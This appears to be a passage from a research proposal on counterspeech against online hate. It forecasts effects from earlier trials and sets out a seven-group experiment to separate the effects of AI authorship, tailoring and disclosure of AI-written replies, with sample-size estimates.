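For a private conversation that people are invited to join, the closest evidence is the Reddit trial by Foote and colleagues, which matches it in format, length, consent and apparent sender. The trial's combined estimate of the change in the share of people who had another comment removed ranged from −7 to +6 percentage points. If 10,000 people are invited and 12% accept, that is between 84 fewer and 72 more people with another removed comment. The range should be wider for a campaign against hate, since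 the trial's participants had mostly sworn at or insulted people. Experiments on conspiracy theories found larger effects in conversations of similar length, but their participants were paid and the outcome was belief rather than behaviour.

The forecast for a reply aimed at bystanders depends on what they are supposed to do. Two field trials tested this kind of reply and measured likes for the hateful post, and both found declines that might be due to chance. If the aim is fewer likes, a fair forecast would be anything from no effect to a fall of about a quarter.

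If the aim is to get bystanders to speak up, the closest study is Wang and colleagues' study of Civilbot. It had only 52 participants, according to Cosola and colleagues, and reactions were mixed, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain and there is no sound basis for a numerical forecast.

### Separating authorship, tailoring and disclosure

The 2024 trial could not separate the effect of authorship from that of tailoring, and it did not test whether disclosing the source matters, which it could. In three studies with 809 participants, Cosola and colleagues report that people were more willing to engage with AI-written counterspeech when they didn't know its source. A trial with seven randomly assigned groups could separate the effects of authorship, tailoring and disclosure.

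| Group | Writer | Reply | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No reply | |
| 2 | Person | Generic | No |
| 3 | Person | Tailored | No |
| 4 | AI | Generic | No |
| 5 | AI | Tailored | No |
| 6 | AI | Generic | Yes |
| 7 | AI | Tailored | Yes |

Comparing groups 4 and 5 with groups 2 and 3 gives the effect of AI authorship. Comparing groups 3 and 5 with groups 2 and 4 gives the effect of tailoring, and comparing groups 6 and 7 with groups 4 and 5 gives the effect of disclosure. No group has a human-written reply with an AI label, because the label would be false.

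Each of these comparisons combines two groups on each side, so 1,450 people per group would be enough to tell 7% from 9%. Comparing each type of reply separately with no reply would take 2,900 people in each of the seven groups, or 20,300 in total. Testing whether tailoring helps an AI 2 points more than it helps a person would take four times as many people per group as testing for an average effect of 2 points.

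The human and AI writers also need the same instructions, or the trial will compare different kinds of message as well as different authors. Their replies should have the same length and strategy and come from the same set of accounts. They should also be posted after the same delay, which would otherwise differ because a person takes longer to write a tailored reply.

The researchers should prepare and check all the replies to a post before they assign the poster to a group. If any reply is unusable, they can drop that post from the whole trial. This would avoid the bias that rejected replies may have caused in the Polish trial.
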